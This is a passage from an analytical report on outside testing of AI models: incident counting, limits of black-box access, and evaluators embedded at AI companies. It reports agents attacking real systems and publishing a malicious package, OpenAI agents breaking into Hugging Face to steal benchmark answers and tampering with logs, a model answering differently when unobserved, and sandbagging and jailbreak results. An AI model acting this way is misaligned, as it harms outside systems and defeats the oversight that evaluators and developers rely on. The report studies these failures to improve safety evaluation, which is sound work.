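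Anthropic made a similar mistake with three other incidents, in which a misconfiguration connected its models to the internet during hacking tests. In July it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When questioned afterwards, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. In Anthropic's replays, unlike AISI's, Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

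Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A dozen runs would have been enough to discover behaviour that common. The audits missed it because nobody had thought of the scenario, so running the existing tests more times would not have helped.

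### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, so they were far from independent trials.

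Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose earlier in development. OpenAI's technical report supports the point about timing, since it identifies the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A developer that tests only release candidates would not have tested it. The argument may not apply to every model involved, since Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes several models taking part.

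METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is consistent with Apollo's argument but does not independently confirm it. The investigators, two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident. Redwood Research notes that checking the claims in OpenAI's own report was out of scope. The findings also limit what follows from Apollo's argument, because the agents were already cheating within four hours, in the middle of a test, and someone watching that test could have noticed. The incident is a good reason to test and monitor models during development, but it does not suggest that tests cannot detect such behaviour.

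In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the common failure in the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident and AISI had allowed access on purpose. Adding the cases together to get an "escape rate" would therefore combine quite different events.

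### Incidents without a count of uses

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Like a successful red-team attack, each case shows that a failure can happen. The total does not show how often it happens, because the expected number of published cases is

$$k = N\,r\,s,$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions in which the failure could have occurred, $r$ is the failure rate, and $s$ is the share of failures that the company finds and publishes. If the 19 cases came from a million sessions, for example, the failure rate would be about one in 53,000 if OpenAI had found and published them all, and one in 5,300 if it had published a tenth. A rise in published cases could mean that models are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that the company is searching harder. A company with no published cases may simply not have looked.

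Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much depends on $N$ and $s$. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and many of those had nothing to do with hacking.

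METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. To calculate an incident rate from such a log, a company would also have to record how many comparable sessions had no incident. AISI could do this for its own 122 runs, but the developer holds the count for real use of a closed model.

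## What closed models keep from outside testers

A tester with an ordinary account on a closed model can do little more than send requests and read answers. This access can prove that a failure is possible, but it provides much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The tester does not know whether requests are filtered or changed before they reach the model, whether the same model will answer tomorrow, or whether the test questions were in its training data.

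### Hidden prompts and filters

Chat services usually add a system prompt to each conversation, and many also run filters on requests and answers. An outsider measures the combined result. If the model writes harmful answers to a share $m$ of requests, and the filter blocks a share $b$ of those answers, the measured harm rate is

$$m(1-b).$$

A measured rate of one harmful answer per 1,000 requests could come from a model with no filter, or from a model that produces ten per 1,000 behind a filter that blocks 90% of them. Ordinary users are equally safe with both, but the second model will give harmful answers ten times as often to an attacker who gets around the filter. A tester who could switch the filter off would be able to tell the two models apart.

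Filters also make a low score on a dangerous-capability test hard to interpret, because they may have blocked answers the model could give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests may keep outsiders from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

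A system prompt can change the harm rate a lot, as Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 showed, and the prompt can change overnight. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

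### One product name, different behaviour

The best-known study of changing behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. One set contained 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labelled every response by hand. The table shows how often each version gave a direct answer, with and without a popular jailbreak.

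| Version | Plain question | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% |

A safety score published for "GPT-4" that spring would have been badly out of date by summer. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but from outside they could not tell whether the change came from a new filter or new training.

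OpenAI offered both versions in the study as dated snapshots, so a careful tester could choose one and name it. The study is therefore not proof of secret changes, though people often cite it as such. Some of the changes were also smaller than they looked. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70%.

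A closed model's behaviour can change even when its version name does not. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and the company found it through user complaints. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a faulty server was likely to stay on it. An outsider running 520 prompts while the bug was active might have sent nearly all of them to a faulty server, or none, and a confidence interval that assumed independent requests would have been far too narrow.

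### Watching for silent changes

Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to monitor an interface. Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times in two periods. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, the difference between the periods is

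$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. Log probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers shuffle the samples between the periods many times and count how often chance alone gives a difference this large. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares whole answers.

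One study followed 189 interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Only three affected closed models, and none affected the 19 interfaces run by OpenAI. The OpenAI result offers limited reassurance because it rests on only 6.9 years of combined observation. By the rule of three, it is compatible with up to 0.43 changes per interface per year, about half the average rate in the study. Nobody could confirm the suspected changes. Two companies did not reply to questions about them, and two others declined to give details.

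Only 23% of the interfaces that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. If one token's score exceeds the other's by $g$, and these are the only two serious candidates, the model picks it with probability

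$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With a perfect tie, the model picks each token half the time. Suppose a small update raises $g$ from 0 to 0.01. At the common setting $T=1$, the probability barely moves, from 50% to 50.25%. At $T=0.001$ it jumps to 99.995%, which a few requests would reveal. The tester finds suitable prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. The researchers tried the method on 131 interfaces and found such prompts easily on most of them.

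An alarm from either method doesn't show what changed, since new computer chips can set it off as well as a retrained model. It is still reason enough for a safety tester to rerun the tests. Both methods can also miss a change if the provider recognises the monitoring requests and answers them from the old model.

### Whether the interface serves the named model

Many people use a model through another company's interface. That company might save money by serving a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the advertised one, under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting these substitutions as a statistical problem in which the auditor has to decide from the answers alone whether they come from the advertised model.

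Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from commercial interfaces with answers from the weights that Meta had released for four Llama models. For two answers to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

$$\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs of answers, $P$ is the released model and $Q$ is the interface. If the two are the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from one source, and the statistic is close to zero. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 interfaces failed the test. The test wrongly fails about 5% of honest interfaces, so chance would explain only one or two. Some of the 11 were further from the released model than an entirely different model would have been.

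Recent tests can detect subtler substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, it caught at least 69% of such cases in 13 of 16 settings and wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But the auditor could run these models for comparison because they were open-weight. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own interface. *KBF* (2026) uses it to check resellers. It caught all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls, although 16 controls cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 17%. Neither approach can check the developer itself, because outsiders have nothing independent to compare the developer's interface with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also evade an audit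 by recognising unusual test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model.

Model substitution has probably already affected published safety research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found their addresses in the code of 187 academic papers. Of the 24 interfaces they tested from three popular resellers, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by patterns in its answers. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers.

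Some resellers' models scored lower on harmfulness than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high. A researcher could therefore report that a jailbreak works on a model that never received it. The identity check is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend the failure rate to the other 14 resellers, so nobody knows how many of the 187 papers have wrong results.

### When the old model is gone

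Developers retire old models because the cost of keeping them available grows with their number. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on language-technology research in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They used an AI model to extract every model named in 74,029 papers. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3% used one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these developers had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions gave an exact version, so readers often can't tell which version the researchers tested.

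Outside testers can quickly lose access to a closed model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider withdrew four of the eight model variants in the study's main results a month after the measurements. Ten of the 15 models the study originally named had disappeared by mid-July 2026.

Shutting down a model does not make earlier results false, and researchers can still analyze its saved answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could compare five scorers because they had saved each model's answers, and anyone could do the same with those answers after the model was gone. But changing the question format or adding a scaffold requires new answers from the model. If someone had found Gringras's missing answer options only after the developers retired the models, nobody could have measured by how many points their absence changed the scores.

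### Leaked questions and logged prompts

A benchmark is meant to test a model on questions it has not seen before. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact wording of some tasks in that benchmark, which tests whether models can repair real software. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

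Leaks can bias a safety test in either direction, depending on what it measures. Leaked answers to questions about pathogens would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Leaked harmful requests would probably make it look safer, because a developer could train it to refuse exactly those requests. If half of a 520-prompt test had leaked and the model always refused the leaked half, only the other 260 prompts would be informative. A run with no harmful answers would then put the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 1.15% instead of 0.57%. If the tester can't rule out that all the prompts leaked, such a run sets no upper limit on that rate for new requests.

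Researchers who test a closed model can leak their test questions to its developer. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's models in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's terms let it train on what people typed there, but not on data sent through the programming interface. The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, though the review found no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. About 94% of the items came from datasets that the researchers had used whole, with no separate test portion.

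*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends treating any item sent to a closed model as potentially compromised for later tests. Avoiding the consumer website reduces the risk, but the tester still relies on the developer's promise about how it uses its logs. Writing new questions for each test is safer but makes results harder to compare over time.

Outsiders have tried to detect leaks from a model's behaviour, for example by asking it to complete a benchmark item. A correct completion is strong evidence of a leak, but a failure is only weak evidence against one, since the model may have learned from the item without memorising it, or a filter may stop it from repeating training text. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that detection can reveal contamination but never rule it out. Most methods need either the training data, which outsiders can't get for a closed model,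 or fragile assumptions about memorisation. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that the signals were less stable in industry models than in controlled settings.

### The argument against black-box audits

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. Apollo Research, one of the organisations involved, summarises the reasoning in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testing a system on a sample of inputs rarely gives a general understanding of it, can produce unreliable results, and offers little help in fixing a failure. An auditor with white-box access can search for attacks more efficiently, by using the model's internals to find which changes to an input bring it closer to a harmful answer. The auditor may also learn why the model behaved well, which would give better grounds for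 expecting it to do so again.

The argument about efficiency is better supported. With access to internals, Angell and colleagues estimated rare harms from far fewer samples than black-box testing needs. In AISI's sandbagging exercise, training brought out hidden abilities better than prompting did. Charnock and colleagues also cite experiments by Che and colleagues (2025) in which attacks on a model's internals or weights uncovered behaviour that ordinary prompts had missed.

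There is less support for the hope that access to a model's internals will show *why* it behaves well. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. It lists many techniques for studying a model's internals, such as erasing a concept from its internal state to see whether its answers change. But these techniques still give an unclear picture of most of what they examine, so researchers can't use them to judge a model's safety or to replace behavioural tests. For now, deeper access is mainly useful for strengthening those tests.

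The later papers also do not independently confirm the 2024 argument. Casper co-wrote the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, and Tlaie co-wrote both that paper and the 2025 one.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, each including everything in the one before.

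| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, versions from earlier in training, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well the filters perform | Finding obvious weaknesses and telling a refusal from an inability |
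| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' verdicts | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Drawing out hidden abilities and estimating rates from fewer samples |
| AL3 (white-box) | All internal activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Attacks on the internals, probes for sandbagging, checking the developer's claims |

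The first two levels include at least 20 working days of testing, and the third includes more. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but acknowledge that other readings of the code are possible.

An ordinary customer has less access than AL1 provides. AL1 is labelled "black-box", but it includes a version of the model without refusal training and the option of turning off the filters, which would let testers tell whether the model can't answer or its answer was blocked. Fine-tuning, the most effective remedy for sandbagging in AISI's exercise, becomes available at AL2. Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers, but they may not let them train a model on dangerous material. Only AL3 gives testers enough information about the training data to investigate properly whether test questions leaked into it.

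None of the levels includes access to a model after it has been replaced, even though Charnock and colleagues say independent replication depends on such access. The model can also change during the 20 days, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one the public gets.

### Rules that restrict testing

Red teamers send requests that a developer's usage policy forbids, so they look like attackers to an automatic monitor. If the developer suspends their accounts, their results become harder to interpret. A campaign that ends after 50 attempts can't show what would have happened after 1,000, and the testers who come closest to succeeding may be the first to lose access. But real attackers face suspension too, so a test that includes suspensions measures the whole service rather than the model alone. Both kinds of test are useful if the tester states which one they ran.

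Providers also restrict access by location. OpenAI warns that using its interface from an unsupported country can lead to suspension, and Anthropic does not allow sales in unsupported regions. Zhang and colleagues see such restrictions, along with price, as reasons why researchers turn to shadow APIs. The restrictions therefore damage measurement by excluding some testers and pushing others towards interfaces that may serve the wrong model.

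*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical one, they would also protect those researchers from losing their accounts. The second protection matters more for measurement, because researchers who lose their accounts can't test the model even if the company has promised not to sue. Deciding who qualifies is hard because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Companies have since given more access to evaluators they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have let British and American government testers examine several versions of their safety filters. Researchers without this access still work under the ordinary terms of service.

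### The case for closure, and a middle way

Developers have good reasons to keep weights private. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals, as people had done with the abliterated models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment. The developer of a closed model can add filters, ban users and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen.

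Giving evaluators deeper access has risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that white-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the weights. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Even honest evaluators might carry trade secrets between the companies they work for.

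These reasons do not justify every gap. Nobody can steal a model by learning its version number or the date of its last update. Charnock and colleagues list the system prompt among the facts that even a security-focused company could share with evaluators. Keeping old models available costs money, but that is a different objection from theft. Much of the damage to measurement therefore comes from choices that a developer could change without releasing any weights.

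The proposed compromise for internals is structured access. The evaluator sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because the evaluator can run almost any procedure without being able to copy the weights. Developers can add expiring accounts, records of every action and confidentiality agreements. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer that evaluators work in a secure room at the company, but consider this unfeasible at present.

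Structured access brings back the identity problem, since the evaluator has to trust that the server is running the right model. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a test with thousands of prompts. Secure enclaves, which isolate a computation inside protected hardware, are another option, though Charnock and colleagues say enclaves need to become more efficient and easier to operate. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 within reach of the leading companies today, which seems right because most of it consists of features that companies have already offered to someone.

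### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers who can't inspect a closed model often study an open-weight one instead. They can keep a copy forever, turn off every filter, retrain the model and look inside. But they need to run it themselves, because a company hosting it may change it without telling users. Of the 37 suspected silent changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models on other companies' servers.

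It is much less certain whether the findings apply to closed models, and the answer depends on the kind of finding. Methods seem to transfer at least sometimes. Tlaie and Farrell mention sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Researchers scaled this technique up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed commercial model. Anthropic also uses interpretability tools on its current models. But in both cases, the developer is studying its own system. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have been most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one.

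Safety figures are harder to transfer from open models to closed ones. Even the small open-weight models that Angell and colleagues sampled differed so widely in how many requests they would sometimes answer harmfully that none of them can supply the figure for a closed model. Gao and colleagues compared how 13 models, five of them closed, continued Wikipedia passages, and found that models from the same family resembled one another more than models of the same size did. An open model as large as a closed one may therefore be a poor substitute for it, although the comparison did not test safety.

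Researchers often study small open-weight models, which adds to the problem. Dong and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44% of the mentions of open-weight models whose size they could determine. Researchers choose them because they are cheap to run, but models this small may have little or no ability to recognise a test or control their written reasoning. A study that finds no sandbagging in an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore poor evidence about whether a system like Mythos 5.2 sandbags.

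A developer could test whether results from open-weight models transfer to its own closed models by repeating published experiments with the same prompts and scorer, then publishing the outcomes whether or not they matched. Twenty such comparisons would show which kinds of result tend to carry over, and the developer would not have to reveal any weights.

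## How outside evaluators have worked with AI companies

AI companies let a few chosen outside evaluators test their models before release, usually with more access than customers get. The evaluators include government bodies such as AISI and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. In autumn 2026, some of them began working inside the companies. The value of their reports as evidence depends largely on what the companies let them see and publish.

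### Testing before release

The early arrangements were modest. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, only after OpenAI had released a version that produced text. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, though some people had taken such work for an audit.

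In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them who had tested their models before release. In its answer about its model o3, published in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs. OpenAI said outside testers received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for release.

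TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, by its own account, had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. METR's capability results for o3 are therefore best read as minimums. METR also said that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

Access had improved by the time of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work:

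- Independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods. For GPT-5, those testing cybersecurity and biology had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's written reasoning.
- Reviews of method, in which outsiders examine tests that OpenAI has run. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, after training copies of it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat that experiment.
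- Probing by specialists, in which biologists, for example, try their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and judge how much it would help a novice.

A system card may list all three as outside assessment, but they support different claims. Someone who reviews methods can spot a badly designed experiment but has to trust the company's numbers, while an independent tester produces new ones.

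Even a tester with good access may decide that the results would mean little, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo found no glaring misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output very often included statements that it might be under test. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments that would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the card, the episode should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

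The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as a guideline for how long an evaluation needs. A minimum like this would help with rushed tests like those METR described. It would have helped less with Opus 4.6, because Apollo needed new methods as well as more time. Apollo has continued to test models before release. Its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception and sabotage and compared the model with its earlier checkpoints.

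### What a tester may not say

OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and others did publish reports after such reviews.

The contracts also treated the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, along with whatever a tester discovered by using it. The definition covered individual versions and snapshots, so a tester who found something alarming in an early checkpoint needed permission to describe it if OpenAI released a different version or never released the model. The terms of the agreement were also confidential by default.

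A simple calculation shows what this control does to the evidence. Suppose that an evaluator would find a serious problem in an unsafe model with probability $d$, and that the company would let the evaluator publish it with probability $s$. If the evaluator never reports a problem in a safe model, the public hears of no problem with probability 1 for a safe model and

$$1-ds$$

for an unsafe one. Take $d = 0.8$ and a reader who starts with even odds. If the evaluator can always publish, silence lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 17%. If the company blocks half of such findings, silence lowers it only to 38%. The evaluator did the same work in both cases.

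Evaluators can recover much of the value lost to redaction if they are allowed to say "the company made us remove something important", because readers then know that findings were blocked. Evaluators have bargained hard for this right, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". It helps only partly, because companies also remove harmless trade secrets, and a reader who sees a notice of redaction can't tell whether the missing information is a trade secret or an important finding.

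### Moving inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may do its worst damage before release, while the company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, and prompting the model cannot reveal these. Evaluation awareness can also make the results misleading. Apollo markets itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the Hugging Face incident fits the first two reasons well.

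When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a particular model. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

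In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

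Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first choice of outside evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, would attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards from inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

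OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices, using its internal tools | Their own reports, with no company veto but with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require |
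| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitors later | Their own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
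| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The two companies treat delay differently from redaction. A redaction removes information permanently, while a delay gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for such time in September. Delay is reasonable for a flaw in a filter, but harder to defend for a finding about a decision the company is about to make, such as a release, because the public would learn of the finding too late.

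### OpenAI's pledge and its pilots

Critics think the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce agrees about its own. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

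The most serious limit is that Transluce can examine internal models but can't publish any results about them. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so under these terms Transluce could have discovered the problem but couldn't have told the public. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report. That committee can act on a finding, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

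Evaluators also face restrictions when they talk to staff. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a research group called Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

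The rule on confirmation has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. An evaluator can still use a rumour to decide which logs to open. The approved list is harder to justify. It may leave out an employee who knows about a problem that managers have missed, and an evaluator who has to ask the company before talking to that person loses much of the benefit of working on site.

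OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for its choice of organisations and for acting voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks it may satisfy the weaker White House accord. This assessment seems right. A six-week pilot with a few models can answer a useful question about OpenAI's tests, but it doesn't give evaluators the access an employee has.

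### What employee-like access produced

Anthropic's arrangement has already led to publications. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the part of the company's August report about the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with a customer account could hardly have judged this, since the answer depends on how much the models help Anthropic's researchers.

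METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows the restrictions that came with that access. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss.

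Readers of such a report have to accept its conclusion largely on METR's authority, because other researchers can't rerun the analysis or check the raw material for mistakes. The report still gives readers a second opinion from evaluators who have seen that material, but embedded evaluators are too new to have a track record showing how often they are right.

Companies' secrecy inherently conflicts with evaluators' need for evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, how much a model speeds up research matters both to a rival and to someone worried about losing control of AI.

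According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies worried that evaluators working inside them could carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. If different people assess each company, though, a difference between two reports may reflect the assessors instead of the companies, as it does when two benchmarks use different judges.

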